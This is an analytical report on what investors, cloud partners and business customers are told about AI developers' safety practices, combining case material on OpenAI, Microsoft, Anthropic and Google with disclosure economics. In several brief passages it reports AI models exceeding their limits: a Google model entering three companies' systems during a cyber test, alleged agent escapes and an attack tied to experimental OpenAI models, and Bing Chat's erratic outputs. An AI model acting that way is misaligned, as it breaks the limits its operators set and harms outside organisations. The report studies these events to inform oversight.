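The fullest account of a private financing document is CNBC's report of 23 March 2026 on one that OpenAI gave to prospective investors early that year. In February, OpenAI had announced $110 billion in funding from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank at a $730 billion valuation, and it was working with banks to raise another $10 billion from a broader group of investors. The document, which CNBC viewed, resembled a prospectus and described risks at length, with sections titled "Risks Related to the Transaction" and "Risks Related to our Business". CNBC did not report whether Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank received the same document or learned more through their own due diligence.

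Most of the risks that CNBC described were commercial. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for a substantial part of its financing and computing power, and a regional conflict affecting the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could severely disrupt OpenAI's supplies. The company estimated that it had committed to spend about $665 billion on computing through 2030, roughly 50 times its 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion. Its long list of risks in 2026 also included its structure as a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit parent. That structure was meant to protect OpenAI's mission, which had been the first thing an investor read in 2019.

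The computing commitments bear on safety because a developer with bills that large loses a great deal by holding back a model. Nothing in CNBC's report suggests that OpenAI made this connection, but an investor could reasonably have asked whether the company could afford to follow its own safety framework's rules on when to halt a release.

CNBC described only one passage about harm to users. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT users or their relatives had filed at least 14 lawsuits in California state and federal courts, blaming its products for mental illness that led to suicide, death or other injury. The company said it was reviewing the cases in light of its "existing industry-leading safeguards and additional efforts" and the complex causes of mental illness. Four months earlier, it had told the public in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it would start with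 the facts and keep the complexity of such cases in mind. The private wording that CNBC quoted was similar to this public statement.

The number of lawsuits is useful to an investor because anyone can check it against court records. OpenAI also gave up little by disclosing it, since the plaintiffs had already made their claims public. The phrase about safeguards is much closer to the vague praise that courts dismiss as puffery. In the passage that CNBC quoted, OpenAI did not name a safeguard, say how often it worked, or identify the competitors it was comparing itself with. An investor who wanted a testable claim about the safeguards would have had to ask for one.

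The phrase also doesn't specify which models the safeguards cover. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them while it trains and experiments with models. If that is true, an investor could learn nothing from a sentence about safeguards in ChatGPT about the experimental models behind the Hugging Face attack in July. The March document also predates that attack and its aftermath. By October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity linked to its models, according to *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026). Investors who bought in the spring would have learned of these events from the news, unless their contracts entitled them to updates.

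CNBC's report on the document did not mention test results, dangerous-capability thresholds or the risk of losing control of a model. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI left them out, because the journalists were condensing a long document for readers interested in Microsoft and a possible share listing. They did note one omission, that the risk factors never named Altman, but they did not say whether the document covered catastrophic risk.

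An OpenAI spokesperson called the passage on Microsoft a standard legal risk factor, unrelated to any prospectus, and said similar language had "been in place for years", according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business*. Microsoft declined to comment, according to Deccan Herald's *OpenAI IPO Risk*. The spokesperson's remark implies that OpenAI also gave investors written risk factors in earlier rounds. Those versions have not become public, so readers cannot compare them to see whether OpenAI's account of safety grew more detailed as its models became more capable.

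### Lawsuits as a source and a subject

In January 2026 OpenAI wrote to its investors and banks about a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. CNBC reviewed the letter, and Storyboard18's *OpenAI warns investors Elon Musk may make "outlandish claims"* summarized CNBC's report. OpenAI warned that Musk would probably make baseless claims. It valued the case at no more than the $38 million he had donated, but acknowledged it could not guarantee the outcome. Musk was seeking $150 billion, and a jury rejected his claims in May, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

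When investors were nervous about a lawsuit, OpenAI gave them an upper limit of $38 million in the letter, at the risk of being proved wrong. Public accounts of its documents include no comparable estimate for a safety failure.

The trial made many internal OpenAI documents public, but it was a poor opportunity to learn about safety practices. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). The two sides therefore had reason to choose exhibits about money, control and the nonprofit's purpose. One exchange concerned a term sheet, a summary of proposed investment terms, for OpenAI's for-profit business. Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, had described the corporate structure as "pretty plain vanilla", according to Lopatto's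 (2026) live courtroom coverage, but his comment does not show whether the term sheet mentioned safety.

### Loans and bonds

Lenders might ask harder questions about disasters than shareholders do, because a lender gets back at most the loan and the interest, while a shareholder can accept a small chance of ruin in return for a large possible gain. Companies that sell bonds privately to institutions usually provide an offering memorandum. Bank loan agreements commonly require the borrower to report events that could seriously damage its business, and a grave safety incident could trigger this requirement even if the agreement never mentions AI.

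OpenAI offers little evidence of what private financing documents say about safety because it had no debt in June 2026, according to *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026). It had also spent just $46 million on capital equipment in a quarter, far less than its computing commitments, because other companies build and own most of the data centers it uses. Some of those companies borrow heavily, and their lenders are exposed to the risk that OpenAI can't pay, so those companies' loan documents may discuss OpenAI's risks. OpenAI did arrange a $4 billion credit line with banks in 2024, so it has presumably signed at least one loan agreement, but the terms are confidential.

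### The documents compared

The table sets out six private documents, or families of documents, in order of date.

| Document | Intended readers | How outsiders learned of it | Safety content | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's notice, 2019 to 2025 | Investors and employees | OpenAI's website and tax return | Mission ahead of profit; nonprofit control | Whether a successor exists |
| Anthropic deck, 2022 | Series B investors | Newsletter by Dominguez | Safety as the main selling point | Whether the deck is genuine |
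| Anthropic deck, early 2023 | Series C investors | Leak to TechCrunch, relayed by AIwire | Constitutional AI | Most of the slides |
| Aestas agreement, April 2023 | Holders of stakes in OpenAI, including staff | Copy online | Mission ahead of profit | What else members received |
| OpenAI letter, January 2026 | Investors and banks | Seen by CNBC, relayed by Storyboard18 | None reported; concerns the Musk lawsuit | Full text |
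| OpenAI investor document, early 2026 | Prospective investors | Seen by CNBC | At least 14 lawsuits over harm to users; praise of safeguards | Whether it covers testing or loss of control |

Five of the six documents are reasonably well attested, and four of those five come from OpenAI. The table has no entries for xAI, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab, all of which have raised more than a billion dollars privately. xAI also borrowed about $5 billion in 2025. These four companies' investors and lenders may have received quite different information.

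The oldest statements in the record concern the mission and governance. Investors can learn from them who may overrule whom, and some are precise enough to enforce, such as the rule on which directors could vote. Litigation risk appears only in the two documents from 2026, after many people had begun to sue OpenAI. General praise of safeguards appears once, beside the lawsuits over harm to users. None of the accounts includes a measurement of safety practices, such as the share of models a developer tested before release or the number of times an agent escaped from a test environment.

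Developers gave figures on subjects other than safety. Anthropic estimated the computation needed for a model it had not yet built, and OpenAI estimated its computing bills to the end of the decade. The lack of safety figures may be partly because the documents that became public are decks, letters, contracts and risk factors. None comes from a data room, where such figures would most likely appear.

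## What cloud partners, distributors and business customers are told

A company that runs a developer's models in its own data centers, or sells them to its own customers, works with those models more closely than most shareholders do, so it may learn things about safety that aren't in any of the financing documents that have become public. How much it learns depends mainly on its bargaining power. A cloud company that has also invested billions of dollars in the developer can negotiate for access to the technology and early warning of big decisions. A firm that builds on a model or resells it gets documentation and perhaps a few negotiated terms. An ordinary business customer usually accepts the developer's standard contract.

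### Cloud companies that also invest

Competition authorities are the best source on the largest deals because they can compel companies to hand over contracts and internal documents. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to provide information about their partnerships. FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, according to public reports collected by staff, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Staff removed or anonymized many details to protect trade secrets, so readers often learn that at least one partnership has a certain term but not which one.

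The partnerships gave the cloud companies direct access to the specifications of advanced models, the methods for developing them, and the processes for testing and deploying them. Those processes could well include safety tests, although staff did not single them out. At least one partnership also let the partners place engineers in each other's teams, and one company described these engineers as "the primary vehicle" for transferring knowledge about technology and intellectual property. An embedded engineer might notice a skipped test or a rushed review that nobody would report to a partner. But the companies wanted the engineers for other reasons, such as making models run faster and supporting training, and the engineers had no duty to look for safety problems.

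Partners shared financial information more regularly. One cloud company could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the exchange of financial and performance data. FTC staff described no similar sharing of safety results. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because they were studying competition and had asked about control, exclusivity and access to computing power.

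Developers also have a commercial reason to be careful about what they share. The cloud companies build their own models, and one described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. At least one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. A detailed account of how a developer finds and fixes dangerous behavior could help a competitor build a better product. Sharing a test result would be easier than sharing the method behind it, but a partner can't judge the result well without knowing the method.

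A partner's access may not extend to most of its staff. Only a few teams at Microsoft could see the code and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) of OpenAI's models, according to a 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Lokmat Times. Microsoft's salespeople may therefore have known little more about the models' weaknesses than their customers did.

### Advance notice and board seats

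FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer, and that at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Either right could matter for safety if it covered a decision to release a model or to weaken a safety framework. The published version of their findings does not show which decisions these rights covered.

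In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Microsoft's formal rights were mostly typical protections for a financial investor. The 2019 and 2021 contracts let it appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but it never did, and the 2023 contract dropped the right. OpenAI had a contractual duty to disclose certain information to Microsoft. The CMA redacted the details but mentioned the duty alongside Microsoft's license to OpenAI's intellectual property, so the duty probably concerned technology more than safety incidents. Senior decision-makers at the two companies also had regular contact.

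Even so, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. It then helped to bring him back by temporarily hiring him and offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, although the CMA concluded that Microsoft had not acted alone.

The following month Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board, a right it gave up in July 2024 while regulators were investigating the partnership. A company spokesperson said at the time that Microsoft would continue to receive information, and that regular stakeholder meetings would ensure "stronger collaboration across safety and security". This is the only explicit mention of safety in the FTC staff's account of consultation and control rights. It comes from a statement to the press, so it doesn't show that Microsoft had a contractual right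 to any particular safety information.

OpenAI also told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research and training, safety work, and commercial products. OpenAI had reason to stress its independence, because it was arguing that Microsoft had no influence over its policy. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019.

Less is known about Anthropic's two big cloud partners, Amazon and Google. Press reports cited by FTC staff describe both companies' shares in Anthropic as non-voting. The CMA closed its preliminary investigations of both partnerships in 2024 because neither deal qualified for a full merger review. As with Microsoft, the CMA was examining control over the company, not partners' access to safety information.

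A partner's rights can also weaken a developer's public safety commitment. OpenAI promised in its Charter that if another project came close to building AGI safely, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made this clause his top safety demand in the 2019 deal with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a project, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation based partly on his notes. Amodei now runs Anthropic, a competitor he co-founded, and his notes give one side of the dispute. If they are accurate, an investor who signed the 2019 notice and read the Charter could not have known that Microsoft had the power to block one of the Charter's central promises.

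### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board specifically to share safety information. Microsoft (2023) described the board, whose processes dated from 2021, in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before it was first released or used in a product. Their teams then prepared detailed documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. These could include outside evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then separately reviewed any product that used the model, because it could add further safeguards there. In Bing Chat, for example, it limited the number of exchanges per session to keep conversations from drifting.

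On paper, this gave Microsoft more safety information than any investor is known to have received, and did so before release, when Microsoft could still change the outcome. Microsoft pointed out that the companies had set up the process well before any law required one.

Microsoft reportedly bypassed the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft didn't have the board's approval, according to the NZ Herald's reprint of the article. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

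Kokotajlo's knowledge was second-hand, and Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw initially denied the claims, according to a copy of the article on The Lowdown Blog (2024). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted the denial and said this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. Microsoft later acknowledged that Bing had run a small test with an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not reviewed beforehand. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi also treated the anecdote as confirmed.

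The *New Yorker* added details in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Tasha McCauley, then a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, learned of it informally. If this account is right, the directors who were supposed to put the mission ahead of profit had no reliable way to learn that a partner had skipped a safety review.

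The board could review only what the two companies submitted. In this case the partner, Microsoft, was the one that knew about the release, although discussions of disclosure to partners usually assume that the developer has the information and the partner needs it.

In its 2023 paper, Microsoft told the British government that the companies had applied the review process to GPT-4. This can be accurate if the review took place after the India test and before the official launch, but a reader would probably assume that no member of the public had used the model before the review. Microsoft could reply that a small test is not a release, though it may have seemed like one to the people in India who received the strange answers. In a document for investors, such a statement might count as a half-truth.

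OpenAI warned Microsoft before the wider launch that building the early model into Bing risked "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023 anyway, and the chatbot soon told users that it wanted to be human. Disclosure to a partner may do little for safety when the partner profits from an early release, unless the contract lets someone else block the release.

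It is unclear how much the board does today. The published text of the CMA's March 2025 decision describes the main features of the partnership but does not mention the board.

### Who decides when OpenAI has reached AGI

Microsoft's contract also made it very important commercially whether OpenAI's models had reached AGI. Microsoft held an exclusive license to OpenAI's intellectual property, but the CMA noted that the license excluded certain technology related to AGI. OpenAI could therefore limit Microsoft's access to its most advanced work by reaching AGI, and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when it had done so. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed to define AGI financially, as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

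The companies changed these terms in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation. They announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, subject to appropriate safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end once the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

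Few known contracts between a developer and a partner include outside verification of a claim about what a model can do. The panel of experts verifying OpenAI's claim would presumably need to see unpublished test results and might have to examine an unreleased model, but they would check whether the model was capable enough, not whether it was safe. If the test were still based on profits, they would spend more time on sales forecasts than on safety evaluations. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what evidence OpenAI would have to provide.

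Under these terms, OpenAI would gain financially if the panel agreed that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft would lose. OpenAI would therefore have an incentive to present its model as exceptionally capable. Its safety framework creates the opposite incentive, because a model that reaches a dangerous-capability threshold needs costly safeguards before release. If OpenAI ever made its case to the panel, anyone who could see both that submission and its safety documents could check whether it had described the same model in the same way.

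### Firms that build on a model or resell it

Many businesses use a model without signing a contract with its developer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each run a platform where customers can choose among models from several developers. FTC staff noted that DoorDash, a food delivery company, uses Amazon's platform to power a voice assistant. Safety information about such a model has to pass from the developer to the platform and then to the business, and the contract at each step can restrict what the next company is told.

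The platforms negotiate hard for some kinds of equal treatment. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company's list of areas where it had sought parity includes the timing of updates, features, support, terms of service, pricing and marketing. Safety information is not on the list, at least in the redacted version.

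A parity clause can still affect safety practices. To launch a model on both services at once, the developer has to tell the platform about it in advance, which gives the platform a chance to ask about test results. But depending on how the contract defines a release, the clause could also make it harder for the developer to try a model with a small group of its own customers first, which is a common way to find problems before a wide release.

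A platform may also change the safeguards around a model. Microsoft built content filters into its service for OpenAI's models and turned on a similar system by default for Llama 2, a model made by Meta. Customers who got Llama 2 elsewhere might not have had that filter. The developer's system card therefore can't fully describe what a reseller's customers get, and those customers would have to ask the reseller which safeguards it has added, changed or removed.

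Microsoft's tools for firms building on its platform mostly concerned everyday failures. They included scores for the severity of harmful content and for groundedness, Microsoft's term for how well an answer matches its source material. In the same 2023 paper, Microsoft discussed tests for dangers in biology and cybersecurity as part of its plans for checking powerful new models that it might train itself. This division makes some sense, because a firm with a customer service bot can act on a poor groundedness score but can do little about a model's knowledge of pathogens. A company that plans to modify a model or give it access to internal systems has more reason to want the results of the dangerous-capability tests.

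European law follows a similar division. The AI Act entitles firms that build on a model to an account of its capabilities and limits, along with details such as its intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture, number of parameters, accepted formats, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also document their evaluation results and adversarial testing in detail, but only for regulators. A European software company can therefore demand a model's input formats but has no clear right to see the results of its bioweapons tests. The Act also protects trade secrets, which gives developers an argument for withholding detail.

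### Ordinary business customers

OpenAI and Anthropic run online trust portals where business customers can read about security and privacy and request further documents. Some are public, but others require accepting a confidentiality agreement. Customers can typically request them before signing the main contract, and can ask for newer versions afterwards.

The most common restricted document is a SOC 2 report. An accountant examines a company's controls against criteria in up to five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 2 report, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. The accountant might check whether the company promptly removes the accounts of employees who leave or encrypts customers' data. The report ordinarily doesn't cover whether a model could help someone make a weapon or act against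 its operators' wishes.

SOC 2 reports have some relevance to serious harm. The controls that protect customers' data may also make it harder to steal a model, which criminals or a hostile government could misuse without any of the developer's safeguards. But each report covers a defined system. If that system is the service customers use, the report may contain little about the separate computers on which the developer trains and stores unreleased models. A customer worried about theft should therefore read the system description before the auditor's opinion. Some developers also hold a certification for managing AI risks, which is more directly about safety but mainly concerns the company's procedures.

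Contracts with business customers also tend to cover data handling more fully than safety practices. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise business customers that they won't train models on their data by default. Customers could enforce this promise, and it addresses something they worry about every day. Developers' data processing terms commonly go further, covering where data is stored, who else handles it and when it must be deleted. Customers rarely receive a comparable promise that the developer will run a given safety test before each release, or keep following its published safety framework.

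Usage policies mention dangerous capabilities, but they mainly impose duties on the customer. A typical policy forbids the customer from using the model to develop weapons or attack computer systems, and lets the developer suspend anyone who breaks the rules. A customer can infer which kinds of misuse worry the developer, but not how often the safeguards stop them. Standard terms commonly cap the developer's liability at about a year's fees, so a customer harmed by a safety failure might recover only a small part of its loss.

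Most business customers therefore rely on the same system cards and safety frameworks as the public for information about dangerous capabilities. These documents can be more detailed than anything on a trust portal, but the customer's contract may not mention them. Very large customers, such as banks and governments, can ask for more, but their agreements are seldom public. The focus on security and privacy may also reflect what customers request. Their security and privacy teams have used standard questionnaires for years, and a company that must answer to its regulator for a data leak has a clear reason to insist on security and privacy terms first.

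### When a test reaches other companies

Incident notice follows the same pattern. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a supplier that handles personal data for a business must tell that business about a data breach without undue delay. Google Cloud makes a similar promise in its standard data processing terms, which define a data incident as a breach of Google's security that leads to the loss or exposure of customer data on systems Google controls.

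An event in 2026 fell outside such definitions. In September, after a press report, Google confirmed that one of its models had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test involving Irregular, a firm that evaluates what AI models can do in cyberattacks. A customer who relied on Google's public statements would have learned about the event about four months after it happened.

Google or Irregular may have told the three companies privately despite the delay, or the companies may have detected the intrusion themselves. But a notice clause protects only those who signed the contract. A company whose systems a model enters by accident may have no relationship with the developer, so it would have to rely on the law or on the developer's willingness to tell it.

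Google's cloud customers probably had no contractual right to hear about the test either, but a business about to let the same model operate its software would have wanted to know that the model had gone beyond the intended limits of a test. The business might have added restrictions or postponed the project.

Reports to regulators would not necessarily have informed customers. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other parts of the definition might apply to an intrusion, depending on the facts, but even then the developer would report it to the state, not to customers.

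An evaluator such as Irregular may work for several developers, and a mistake in one test environment could exist in another. The evaluator would want to warn its other clients quickly, but it might owe the first client confidentiality about the test. A contract could solve this by letting the evaluator share the technical cause without naming the developer or the model. The contract could also specify whether the developer or the evaluator must contact a company whose systems a model has entered, and how soon, so that neither waits for the other.

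## Why developers disclose, and why they stay silent

Public accounts of developers' private financing documents include no measurements of safety practices. This is puzzling because a classic result in economics implies that sellers with anything good to report will report it, since buyers assume the worst of sellers who stay silent. The result holds only under strict conditions, and most explanations for developers' silence involve one of those conditions not being met.

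### Why silence looks like bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of closed boxes, each holding between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box, and buyers know that he knows. He can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If he says there are at least six, buyers conclude there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. He therefore does best by stating the true number, even if he has no competitors and will never see these customers again.

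The same reasoning applies to developers selling shares. Suppose the quality of their safety practices ranges from 0 to 100, with every level equally common, and investors pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every developer stayed silent, investors would expect 50, so each developer above 50 would reveal its quality to get a better price. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too, and the average of the rest would fall to 12.5. This process, which economists call unraveling, would continue until the only developers left were those at zero, who gain nothing by disclosing.

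In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism". This works only because the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back.

In laboratory experiments, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that senders withheld unfavorable information and that receivers were not suspicious enough of their silence. Professional investors may do better, but only if they notice that something is missing.

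If Grossman's conditions held for AI safety, a law against lying would be enough to get the facts to investors. American law, which punishes false statements to private investors but mostly allows silence, would then work well.

### What disclosure costs

Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, showed that unraveling stops partway if disclosure is costly. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, teaches a simplified version of the model. Suppose disclosure costs a developer the equivalent of 20 points. A developer of quality T ends up with T − 20 if it discloses. If everyone below T stays silent, the silent group's average is T/2, so that is the price investors pay for silence. The developer at the cut-off does equally well either way:

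T − 20 = T/2, so T = 40.

A developer at 60 nets 40 by disclosing and would get 20 by staying silent. A developer at 30 would net only 10 by disclosing, so it stays silent and gets 20, and investors can't distinguish it from a developer at 5 that is also silent. The cut-off for disclosing in this example is always twice the cost. At a cost of 5, only developers below 10 would stay silent, while at a cost of 50, all of them would.

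Smith adds that disclosure doesn't change the average price, because investors who judge correctly pay the right amount on average with or without it. The cost of disclosing is therefore a pure loss to the sellers. In the example, developers net 38 points on average when those above 40 disclose, compared with 50 if all of them could commit to silence. The model leaves out any effect of disclosure on how carefully developers behave, which is the main reason the public might want disclosure. But the model explains why a developer might oppose an industry-wide norm of disclosure even if its own results were good.

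Developers already run tests for their own safety frameworks, so writing up the results is probably a small burden compared with the risk of giving competitors valuable information. According to Smith, the decision to disclose depends heavily on whether good news for the company is also good news for its competitors. A developer that announces a technical lead may discourage competitors, so it has good reason to announce it. But if it explains a cheap way to stop a model from helping with weapons, its competitors, including its own cloud partners, can copy the method.

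Disclosure can also help attackers. If a developer reports that one attempt in fifty gets past a safeguard, attackers learn that it is worth trying repeatedly, and they would learn more from a description of the successful attempts. Developers can reduce this danger by disclosing under a confidentiality agreement or by waiting until they have fixed the flaw. Some silence is therefore responsible, but an investor can't easily tell whether a silent developer is repairing a flaw or ignoring it.

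Specific claims also give future plaintiffs something to sue over, and a developer's safety policies can make political enemies. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attributed the label to Dario Amodei's refusal to remove safeguards from the company's model. Anthropic later warned investors that disagreement with its political and social positions could hurt the company, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A developer watching this dispute may prefer not to disclose exactly what its safeguards forbid.

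The simple model assumes that disclosure costs every seller the same, but Smith notes that critics often question this assumption. In AI safety, disclosure probably costs developers with bad results the most, because they risk attacks and lawsuits as well as a lower price. If so, silence should worry investors more than the simple model implies.

Disclosure also depends on how much investors will pay for safety. Suppose the price rises by only a tenth of a point for each point of quality. A developer of quality T would get T/10 before costs if it disclosed and T/20 if it stayed silent, so disclosing would gain it T/20. Even the best developer, at 100, would gain only 5 points. A cost of 5, which silenced only the worst tenth of developers when investors paid full value for safety, would now silence all of them. If investors care little about safety, developers can stay silent even without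 large secrets to protect or serious legal fears.

### When there may be nothing to show

Competition can't explain every decision to withhold information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In Smith's account, Dye's answer is that investors can't be sure a manager has the information, and a manager who doesn't have it can't prove its absence.

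Suppose that disclosure is free but half of all developers have no evidence of their quality. Out of 100 developers, 50 have nothing to show, and their average quality is 50. Among the other 50, those below the cut-off T hide their results. There are T/2 of them, and their average quality is also T/2. Investors pay each silent developer the average for the whole silent group, and at the cut-off that price equals T:

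(50 × 50 + T/2 × T/2) ÷ (50 + T/2) = T.

This simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, which gives T ≈ 41.4. About 21 developers with bad results stay silent, alongside the 50 that have no results to disclose. The 21 have an average quality of about 21 but receive a price of 41. They gain at the expense of the developers without results, which are worth 50 on average but also receive 41.

As more developers have evidence, it becomes harder for those with bad results to hide them by staying silent. If only a tenth of developers lacked evidence, the cut-off for disclosure would fall to about 24. Tests of whether a model can help with dangerous biology are fairly well developed, so a large developer that is silent about them probably has results it could share. But researchers have no settled way to measure the chance that an agent will escape its operators' control, so an investor who hears nothing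 about that risk can't tell whether the developer has bad results or none.

In the model, a developer lacks evidence only by chance, but developers choose which tests to run. A developer that expects a bad result may prefer not to run the test, especially since a record of the result could later help a plaintiff prove that the developer knew of the danger.

Investors face a related problem when a developer shows them only some of its evidence. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, so the salesman reports the most favorable ones. The buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he was shown, but he can conclude this only if he knows how many facts there were.

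Suppose a developer's test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and it puts the best three in a pitch deck. If it ran 20 tests, the third-best score will average about 86. If it ran 200, the third-best will average about 99, though its models are no safer. Investors can't correct for this unless they know how many tests the developer ran. Incident counts have the same problem. If California's allegation about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents is right, readers of the public accounts knew that agents had escaped control but couldn't have worked out how many cases were missing.

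### Praise and costly signals

Grossman pointed out that a doctor might tell patients "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" because explaining his actual contribution to medicine would take years. Nobody can check the claim, since he hasn't defined "best". OpenAI's claim to "industry-leading safeguards" in the early 2026 investor document can't be checked for the same reason.

Economists call free and unverifiable statements cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) showed that such statements convey less as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. In the standard example, adapted to a scale from 0 to 100, an adviser always wants the listener to act as if the truth were 10 points higher than it is. The listener can learn at most whether the truth is above or below 30. If the adviser used a finer scale, he or she would be tempted to exaggerate,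 and the listener would stop believing the reports.

A developer selling shares has a stronger motive to exaggerate than this adviser, because it wants the highest possible price whatever its quality. If investors paid more for shares in developers that called their safeguards excellent, every developer would do so, and investors would learn to ignore the claim. Cheap talk can be more informative when both sides want to avoid the same accident. A developer's private warning to a cloud company about to launch the developer's model may be more informative than general assurances to a new investor, because the developer and the cloud company would share the blame for a failure.

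A seller can also make a claim believable by doing something that would be harder or more expensive for a worse seller. In the best-known example, which Milgrom mentions, Michael Spence argued that talented workers signal their ability by getting more education than less talented ones. A warranty can work the same way, but Grossman makes a different argument about warranties. A buyer can't easily verify how well a manufacturer built a car, but can see whether it breaks down, and will be suspicious of a seller who refuses to cover breakdowns in full.

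A developer could similarly promise to compensate customers for specified failures. In practice, its standard terms usually cap its liability instead, so customers learn little from the contract about how much the developer trusts its safeguards. The cap doesn't prove the product is unsafe, because software companies commonly impose such caps. Warranties are also less convincing for the largest risks, because a developer can't credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

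Giving up revenue is another costly signal. Anthropic put military business at risk when it refused the Pentagon's request to remove safeguards, so the refusal was better evidence of the company's commitment than a statement of values, though it provided little evidence of how well those safeguards worked.

### What developers gain from disclosure

These one-time sales leave out some of the reasons developers have to disclose. Managers often volunteer bad news, and Smith cites research finding that they do so more often than the standard models can explain. Possible reasons include wanting a reputation for being forthcoming and fearing lawsuits over news that comes out late. Frontier developers raise money from investors repeatedly, so one that hides a serious incident in one funding round may find that investors trust it less in the next.

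Disclosure can also reassure cautious customers. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Morningstar for its article *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that maintaining users' trust was one of Anthropic's main hurdles. He expected the company's next test to be winning large, repeatable deployments in industries such as healthcare and financial services. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and financial results, according to NDTV Profit. A hospital or bank has a practical reason to ask how a model behaves before using it with patients or clients. Its questions may matter more to a developer than an investor's do, because the developer can lose a sale immediately.

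Being known for careful safety work can also help a developer recruit researchers. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future models, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month. But an experienced researcher can ask friends inside a company how it handles safety, so putting more in investor documents may do little to help the developer recruit.

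A record of disclosure also protects a developer against later claims that it concealed a danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough safety documentation can also reduce liability for the harm itself. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat lacked a working radio receiver, even though many other tugboats lacked one too. A developer that can show it followed a recognized standard would have a better defense than one that only did what its competitors did.

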